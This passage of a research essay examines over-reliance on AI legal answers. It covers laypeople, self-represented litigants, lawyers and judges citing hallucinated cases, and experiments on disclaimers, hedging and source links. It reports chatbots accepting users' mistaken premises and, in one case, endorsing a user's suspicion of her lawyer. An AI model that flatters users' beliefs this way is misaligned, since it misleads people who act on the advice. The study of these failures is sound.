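An answer can also be persuasive because it accepts the user's story. One question in the legal experiments came from a person whose council had refused planning permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT's answer assumed that the fence needed permission and advised the person to comply with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits doesn't need planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. In another case, the user gave the wrong name for a traffic law. ChatGPT repeated the name and described what the supposed law said, while the lawyer worked out which Act the user probably meant.

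ChatGPT's answer will not surprise a reader who already believes the council is in charge of the fence. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. According to Nippon, ChatGPT also endorsed Dela Torre's suspicion that her lawyer was manipulating her, and she then fired him. This evidence suggests that people are least likely to check answers that match what they already think, though it doesn't measure how often agreement with the user causes over-reliance on legal answers.

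The first answer a person sees may also anchor how they judge what they read afterwards. Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and they always saw the chatbot's answer first. One matching page could then seem like enough confirmation. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they had no group that saw the search results first to test it against. The same could happen with the tenancy deposit rules, where someone who starts with an outdated answer can find plenty of old pages that agree with it.

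Checking also takes effort, and sometimes money. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a web search was one click away, yet nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary website. Lack of time seems to explain less than one might expect. In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, but those who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with no time limit (74.6%).

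In a third study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers but still followed more than half. Participants without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the study cannot show which helped more. People with legal problems already have a strong motive to get the answer right, but they rarely get quick feedback. The person who gave a house to their sister might first learn of the mistake from HMRC, long after they could have changed the plan.

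People who cannot afford other help may have little choice but to rely on an AI tool's answer. None of these experiments tested this, because every participant either could have used other sources for free or had no real problem to solve. Court records provide some indirect evidence.

### People who go to court without a lawyer

For about two decades, self-represented litigants took part in roughly 11% of civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that cases with self-represented litigants were 62% more numerous that year than in 2019, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3%. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from people who would not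 otherwise have sued, although some may have given up their lawyers.

Shah and Levy argue that this increase is hard to explain without generative AI. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and is nearly absent from patent and securities cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the federal government has also cut back its own enforcement of civil rights and consumer law, leaving people to bring cases themselves. Those cuts could well have contributed in 2025, but they are a weaker explanation for why the share had already risen to 14.5% in the year to September 2024, before most of them took place.

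Estimates of how many people write their court papers with AI depend on the method. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that start a case. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% from early 2026, which is close to the figure Kalish quotes. Georgetown Law fairly criticises the detector as a proprietary "black-box", but the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI tools were widely available.

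*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked only at complaints by self-represented people in civil rights cases and a broad category of cases under other statutes. Its test for AI writing combined three features: sentences of similar length, words that AI models use unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. This figure covers the whole period from late 2022 to 2025, so it would be lower than Shah and Levy's figure for early 2026 even if both methods worked perfectly.

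The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged look more professional but do somewhat worse in court:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is not statistically significant, since the percentages amount to about 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333. The table also includes only cases that have ended, so it leaves out many recent ones. The dismissal figures don't count settlements, which may be the best result a plaintiff can hope for.

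The higher dismissal rate could mean that AI tools spoil good claims, for example by citing irrelevant cases. It could also mean that they encourage people to file weak claims that would otherwise never have reached court. Over-reliance could be involved either way, but losing a good claim is more serious than losing the $405 filing fee and a lot of time on a hopeless one. Researchers can't use court records to distinguish the two explanations, because the records don't include what the chatbot told the person. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that courts have begun to receive filings from people without lawyers that contain invented citations and confident misstatements of law, which is at least direct evidence that some litigants don't check the answers they get.

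Cohen-Sasson also tested whether poverty explains the use of AI. People who cannot afford the filing fee can ask the court to waive it. Fee waivers appeared in 27.3% of the flagged cases and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. So the new litigants do not seem to be mainly the poorest. Many may still be unable to afford a lawyer, since a federal lawsuit costs far more than the $405 filing fee.

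### Compared with no help at all

Defenders of these tools can reply that comparing them with a good lawyer is unfair when many people would otherwise get no help. In the example at the start of this section, the user's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.875 despite an over-reliance rate of 80%. With the same user accuracies, a tool would only have to be right about 53% of the time to beat no help. The tools in recent tests are usually far more accurate than that, at least on the questions tested.

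Cohen-Sasson makes a similar point about the courts. If AI helps more people file and the success rate stays the same, more people will win. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, so a constant success rate would produce about 55% more wins. Many people also value being heard, even if they lose. But there would also be about 55% more losses, and defendants would have to pay for more lawyers.

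The argument for using AI is strongest when doing nothing is dangerous, as for a tenant facing eviction. Someone thinking about giving away a house or starting a lawsuit can usually do nothing without much harm, and a wrong answer may persuade them to go ahead. Shah and Levy found that almost all the growth in self-representation in federal courts came from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The federal figures are therefore weak evidence about the people with the best case for using AI. Most eviction and debt cases go to state courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation in the United States.

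A randomised trial could test the argument properly. It would need more than one comparison, because most chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey also had other help. Researchers could recruit several hundred tenants facing eviction and offer some an AI tool, some an adviser and some only the court's usual leaflets. They would compare how many tenants in each group responded on time, kept their homes or reached a settlement, and how much they paid. Trials of human help are feasible. Shah and Levy cite an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2013) as evidence that legal assistance materially improves outcomes.

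Researchers running an AI trial also can't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT at home, so they would have to record which tools each person used and measure the effect of offering a particular one. It would be unethical to plant wrong answers, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles, so lawyers would have to grade the tool's real answers without knowing how the cases turned out. The researchers could then see what tenants did after a wrong answer.

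Measuring how often tenants follow wrong answers would take a large trial. If the tool were right 90% of the time on the main question in each case, 500 tenants would receive only about 50 wrong answers. If 40 of those 50 tenants followed them, the estimated over-reliance rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The trial would also have to follow people who never went to court, because court records would not show that a chatbot had wrongly told a tenant to move out.

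## Over-reliance among lawyers, judges and other professionals

Courts keep finding material invented by AI in lawyers' filings, and sometimes in judges' own rulings. Lawyers should be harder to mislead than tenants, because they know how to look up a case, many subscribe to a legal database, and a judge can fine them for citing a decision that doesn't exist. In experiments with law students, however, AI mostly made legal work better and faster.

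### What the court records count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a public database of these failures in spring 2025. It listed 1,522 decisions from around the world when its newest entry was from 29 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

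Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, and Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries.

The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most legal professionals now use general AI tools at work. If lawyers used AI in three times as many filings as the year before, and better tools halved the share of those filings that contained a fake case, the number of filings with fake cases would still rise by half.

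The count is also incomplete because, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court then reported. Even counts of published decisions differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw a similar one to 797. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 by including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

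Invented cases are also the easiest errors to notice. Of the 50 newest decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May, 42 involved something fabricated, and six involved only false quotations or misdescriptions of real cases. Misgrounded citations probably make up a much larger share of errors than six in 50, because an opponent has to read the cited case to find one.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, but the recent figures will probably rise. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, which may be right, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg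 Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably find more from 2026 as well.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. They worked at 129 firms or public offices. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. One family-court lawyer got into trouble in four cases within 30 days.

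These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to make such mistakes. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. Plaintiffs' lawyers may be overrepresented partly because many people who sue hire small firms. Her explanation is still plausible, because lawyers with heavy caseloads and little support have the most to gain from a tool that saves time and no one else to check their drafts.

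Large firms make these mistakes too. A partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI on the responsible use of AI, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes, according to The News' *Lawyering is thinking*. In England, a barrister relied on an invented ruling in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, one of at least 25 cases from 2026 listed in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

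ChatGPT is the tool that lawyers name most often, but about four-fifths of the American lawyer entries don't record which tool the lawyer used, so they can't show whether ChatGPT accounts for most of them. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 entries. About 57 of these (49%) mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 (26% to 34%) mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that lawyers who use specialist products get caught much less often than their share of AI users would suggest.

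### From *Mata* to *Farris*

Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca made the problem famous. He claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. His lawyers filed a brief in a federal court in Manhattan that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed their supposed text, which also came from ChatGPT.

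Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks quotes, but he based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' later conduct, when they avoided finding out the truth and made misleading statements to the court. The original mistake was over-reliance, and the attempt to catch it failed because the lawyer used the same tool to check its output.

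Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then loaded its full text into their databases, with working links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up *Varghese* in either database might have found it.

*United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit's April 2026 decision about false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, shows how the problem has changed. The cases cited were real, so somebody had to search them for the quoted words to catch the error. According to LLRX, the lawyer's staff seem to have used the tool after August 2025, so the errors can't be attributed to the early versions that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

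Lawyers sometimes misunderstand what an AI tool does. Outside counsel for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings had cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who prepared them had believed that the firm's AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The platform did neither, but given that belief, skipping the check would have been careless yet understandable.

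A lawyer may rely on AI without setting out to use it. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. A rule against using chatbots for research might not have prevented this.

### When the court makes the mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it misquoted earlier decisions and got some of their outcomes wrong. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named parties who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted the law.

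Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized both rulings, Bloomberg Government reports. The judges told him in October that an intern had used ChatGPT on the New Jersey opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the Mississippi order. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. The judges had therefore relied on staff who relied on AI tools, rather than weighing and accepting an AI answer themselves.

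A false citation in a ruling does more damage than one in a brief, because a judgment can bind people even when it is wrong. It is also harder to correct, because opposing lawyers have good reason to attack each other's citations, but a lawyer who spots a fake case in a ruling has to point out the mistake to the judge who made it.

Two Indian cases show that such errors can survive review. In the first, described by Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, a tribunal allowed an insolvency case to proceed based on six authorities, three of which did not exist. According to the bank, neither side had cited them. They survived a first appeal before the Supreme Court noticed in July 2026. In the second, a trial court relied on four invented authorities. A High Court let the decision stand because the legal reasoning seemed sound, but the Supreme Court intervened because it considered the integrity of the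 process to be at issue.

The High Court's view is understandable, since a bad citation doesn't make a correct conclusion wrong. But the losing party is entitled to know why they lost, and they can't test reasoning that relies on cases nobody can read.

### Experiments with retrieval and reasoning tools

Court records show only the cases where AI use went wrong, so researchers have studied its effect on ordinary legal work by giving law students realistic tasks and grading the results. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial with GPT-4. Students worked much faster with the model, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

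Newer tools did better. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared two of them: Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The working paper had 127 participants, all law students at Michigan or Minnesota. Each student completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, and the researchers assigned the combinations at random. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives the results, compared with working without AI:

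| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, where it improved | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, on five of six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Productivity | 38% to 115% higher | 34% to 140% higher |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

Productivity combines quality with speed, so a memo that was 15% better and took 30% less time would mean about 64% more quality per hour. A later version of the abstract gives a single range of 50% to 130% for both tools, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gain.

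Quality improved on four of the six tasks, but not on the one that involved drafting a contract. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. This is the most important result for over-reliance, because a polished memo is easier to trust than a clumsy one with the same number of legal mistakes.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* found fewer hallucinations in work done with Vincent, which uses retrieval, than in work done with o1-preview. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students who had no AI. Hallucinations were rare with both tools, though. Each student used each tool twice, which makes about 254 pieces of work per tool. Even if every hallucination was in a different piece, o1-preview's 11 would affect only about 4% of the pieces and Vincent's 3 about 1%. OpenAI has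 released much better models since o1-preview, so the 4% figure is mainly of historical interest.

The trial also didn't measure over-reliance as the share of the tools' wrong answers that students followed. That would require a record of every mistake the tools made, including those the students caught and removed. Eleven hallucinations in the finished work could mean that the students missed 11 out of 12 or 11 out of 100.

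### Does early help weaken later reasoning?

A lawyer who lets AI read the law may produce a good memo and then be lost when a judge asks a question. Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz expected to find this when they ran the trial in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026). They gave about 100 Minnesota law students an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that bind the later owners of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes four tasks:

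1. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo explaining the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, with no AI and no sources.
3. They had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's situation. They could look at their first memo but could not use AI.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everybody used Gemini.

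AI improved students' first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. It made no difference to the multiple-choice test, where the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers. Both groups did the third task without AI, and the students who had used it earlier did better, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Schwarcz thinks AI gave the students a better understanding of the law, which they then carried into the next task. He points out in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first memo. But a simpler explanation fits equally well. The students had their first memo in front of them during the third task, and those who had used AI had a better one. On the closed-book test, when they had no notes, the two groups did equally well. That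 test had only six questions, so it could have missed a real difference in understanding. Still, the results are stronger evidence that AI produced good notes than that it improved the students' reasoning.

This is still good news, since lawyers do work from notes and the feared loss of understanding did not appear. But the result may depend on how the students used the tool. The researchers told them to read the sources themselves, check the AI's account against them and ask follow-up questions. The students also had only 12 pages to read. A lawyer with 300 pages and no such instructions could easily learn less.

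A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that they had tested the limit beforehand and that these students used 69 minutes on average. This doesn't entirely answer the objection, because an average so close to the limit could mean that many of them ran out of time. The researcher also replied, more convincingly, that lawyers often work under tight deadlines.

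### What went wrong in revision

In the trial's last task, weak memos improved when students revised them with AI, but strong ones got worse. The lowest scorers gained nearly two points and some of the best memos lost as many as eight, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas.

In this closed exercise, AI hallucinated no more than the students did, so invented cases did not cause the damage. Schwarcz suspects that the tool subtly changed the students' wording, which made careful statements vaguer or more repetitive. The students were tired after nearly three hours and had little time left, so they accepted the changes. He admits that this is speculation, though it matches his own experience with AI. A program that checks citations would not flag such a memo.

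Part of the pattern would probably have appeared without any AI. The highest marks often partly reflect luck with the grader, so they tend to fall on a second marking, and the lowest marks tend to rise for the same reason. There was no group that revised without AI to show how much of the change was luck. The finding does have some support from an exam experiment with GPT-4, reported in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), in which the effect of AI depended heavily on how good the student was to begin with.

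A supervisor would find it hard to apply a rule that only weaker writers should use AI for revision, since few lawyers consider themselves weaker writers. It is safer to avoid accepting AI edits wholesale at the end of a long day.

### When professionals ignore the machine

AI assistance doesn't always affect legal work. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. Students who had AI-generated highlighting finished about 30% faster, and their work was just as good. One-sentence AI summaries made no measurable difference. Students who had both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which already used the model commercially.

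Judges sometimes disregard automated help. The evidence comes from criminal justice and concerns numerical risk scores, which are very different from answers to legal questions. Nielsen and colleagues review a study of Virginia, which gave judges a score for each defendant in the hope of sending fewer low-risk people to prison. Judges were more lenient than the scores recommended towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. In Travis County, Texas, however, similar scores reduced the number of people in jail before trial.

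Professionals don't automatically defer to a machine. A judge who has just seen the defendant already has an opinion, and following a risk score saves no work. But a lawyer who asks a tool about an unfamiliar point of law has no opinion yet and can paste the answer straight into the brief. This difference may explain why over-reliance looks much worse with legal drafting than with risk scores, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

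### Consultants, caseworkers and compliance staff

Benefits caseworkers, tax preparers and compliance staff also answer questions about rules, but trials with law students are weak evidence about these workers. Their jobs involve many short questions instead of one long memo, and usually no opponent checks their answers for mistakes.

Recent failures at large consulting firms suggest what can happen without an opponent to check the work. In August 2025, Deloitte delivered a A$439,000 report to a government department in Australia that misspelled a Federal Court judge's name and attributed words to her that were not hers. It also invented a second judge and cited nonexistent academic papers, according to dustincoledata, in *Why do AI models hallucinate*. EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations proved to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. A month later, KPMG withdrew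 one after outsiders could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. These are anecdotes about reports that the public could read, whereas most compliance advice stays inside a company.

As with members of the public, a good tool could improve caseworkers' answers on average even if they followed all its mistakes. Caseworkers working alone tend to make different mistakes, so a claimant who gets a wrong answer from one may get the right answer from a colleague. But if everyone in the office follows the same tool, they will all make the same mistake about the same sort of claimant. A colleague's second opinion would then not catch the mistake, and the office may take the agreement as proof that the answer is right. An experiment with caseworkers would therefore have to measure which errors they share as well as how many they make.

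### How better work and serious errors go together

The trials and the court records are compatible, partly because there are so many lawyers. Suppose American lawyers file a million AI-assisted documents in a year, and AI improves nearly all of them, but one in 2,000 contains a fake case that a court notices. That would produce 500 embarrassing decisions a year, more than the 361 lawyer entries that Vaquill AI counted for most of 2026. At the same rates, a trial with 127 students would look like a success, because few or none of their documents would contain a fake case.

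An average score also gives little weight to rare but serious errors. Suppose 100 briefs would score an average of 60 without AI. With AI, 96 of them score 70, and the other four score 40 because each contains an invented case. The average still rises to 68.8. The invented case lowers a brief's score by 30 points, but a court may throw out the whole brief, and that client gets no benefit from the 96 better ones.

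Conditions in the trials were also more favorable than in practice. Bednar and colleagues gave their students all the sources, told them to check and paid them for good work. A solo practitioner may have to find the sources, and pays for the time spent checking. If a brief cites ten cases and each takes five minutes to open and read, the check takes 50 minutes. On a four-hour task, a tool like Vincent would save between about 34 and 89 minutes, so a proper check could use up most or all of the saving. The students' times included whatever checking they did, but they didn't have to satisfy a judge. A lawyer who skips the check keeps the time saved and usually faces no consequences, and the better the tool, the longer this continues before anything discourages it.

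Some lawyers avoid that work even after someone has shown them the error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that led to the largest lawyer's penalty in the American entries, $110,204.38, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. Vaquill AI reports that the court called this a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar response in *Leiske v. Kidd*, by a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After being told that the quotations in his brief did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 in November 2026.

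## What warnings and other interface features change

A lawyer who opens every cited case loses much of the time an AI tool saved, and a tenant may not know where to check an answer. Designers therefore add features meant to make checking easier or more likely. A feature helps if people follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, so experiments need to measure both. Few do, and most of those use tasks from general knowledge, medicine or shopping rather than law.

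### The standing disclaimer

Many chatbots show a fixed line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and legal tools often add that the output isn't legal advice. Companies have a reason to keep these warnings because they can help in court. The warnings should also remind readers to check the output.

A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, an answer with the disclaimer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the tool instead showed a warning on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, then out of 1,000 answers, 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones would carry the warning. An answer with a warning would be wrong 40% of the time, and one without a warning less than 5% of the time, which would help a reader decide what to check.

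New users can still learn from a fixed warning that chatbots make mistakes, but they only need to learn this once. After a few weeks, they stop noticing the warning.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the standard warning in a randomised trial in medicine and found that it failed (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review also found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard for chatbots that organisations run under their own name.

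Studies of stated trust are much less useful. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages on finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in different places or none. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. One person felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. People were clearly poor judges of what had influenced them, since they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at no more than 3.40 when there was one.

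A warning may also fail when people take it in, because vague doubt does little to change what they accept. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to review AI plans for everyday decisions. Some plans broke a stated requirement. Afterwards, the researchers explained each error and asked whether the person had noticed it. People who had noticed the specific problem accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, close to the 92% among those who had noticed nothing. The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on people's recollections, but the gap is very large. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 77 people, where those who over-relied heavily on the AI accepted misinformation despite hesitating.

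Models have also included warnings in their answers. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies have been dropping these from medical answers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, told O'Donnell that this makes people worry less about false advice and so use the tools more. Companies may have dropped warnings from legal answers too, but O'Donnell's evidence is about medicine.

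### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A model can mark a particular answer as uncertain, for example by starting it with "I'm not sure, but". This should work better than a fixed warning because it can appear only where the reader needs it.

How an answer expresses confidence affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Small changes in wording also mattered, with people relying on 52% of answers for "I'm pretty sure" and 92% for "I'm quite sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be partly chance.

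Yazan and colleagues built on an earlier experiment that measured how an AI's hedging affects people's accuracy. In that experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. People who saw plain AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for people who saw answers half of which began with doubt expressed in the first person. People with no AI got 74.2% right, so hedging mostly offset the loss of accuracy caused by this very inaccurate tool. More impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

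The researchers hedged answers at random, whether they were right or wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. That looks like a good trade, but only because the AI was wrong so often. If a tool is right with probability $p$, hedging every answer pays only when

$$(1 - p) \times 8.4 > p \times 3.0$$

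which means that $p$ must be below about 0.74. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, hedging everything would cost about two percentage points of accuracy. If it hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, as in the earlier example, people would get about two more questions right per 1,000. That is a tiny gain, though people might pay more attention to a hedge that was usually justified, and avoiding one wrong tax bill may be worth several rejected right answers.

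Hedging also has a commercial disadvantage. People who saw answers that expressed doubt in the first person were less willing to rely on the system in future, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among those who saw plain answers.

Designers can show a chatbot's confidence with a label or a percentage instead of words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 77% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a legal matter. But in interviews, eight young users disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked, so the user wouldn't need to.

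Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with one of several confidence or source indicators or with none. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants did not have to make a decision based on the answer, so the experiment did not test whether the indicators would lead people to follow fewer wrong answers.

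A single confidence percentage would be especially unhelpful in law because it mixes different kinds of doubt. The chatbot may lack a fact about a tenant, the courts may not have settled the point, or the search may have found nothing relevant. The tenant can supply a missing fact, but only if the answer identifies it.

### Source links and quoted passages

Links let the reader compare the answer with its source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links by asking 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table applies these results to a tool that is right 90% of the time.

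| With the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | User accuracy if the tool is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 74.2% |

Links alone reduced over-reliance the most, by ten percentage points. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. With an accurate tool, combining an explanation with links gives the best overall result, although people still follow more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. Links alone would give better results than the combination only if the tool were right less than about 57% of the time. All these figures assume that people would treat a better tool the same way. The questions were also ones that most people get wrong without help.

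Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When people did open one, they took about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1) and answered correctly more often. But when the AI was wrong, they were still right only 37.0% of the time after opening a link, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. People who choose to open links may be more careful in general, so the links may account for only part of the difference.

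The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Legal links are harder to use, because a reader may have to find one condition on a long page or work out which part of a judgment is binding. Kim and colleagues included legal questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, in a preliminary study of 16 people. Those participants opened sources much more often, but they were thinking aloud for the researchers. Online, people may prefer to do their own searches. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, pages linked by the chatbot made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited.

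A quoted passage next to the answer saves the reader from opening the link, which is why most of the users Warren and colleagues interviewed liked excerpts. A quotation could also have exposed GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about giving a house to a sister. If that answer came from the passage on spouses and charities, a reader who saw it would have a good chance of noticing that it doesn't list sisters. But a quotation that leaves out an exception further down the page can make an incomplete answer look better supported than it is.

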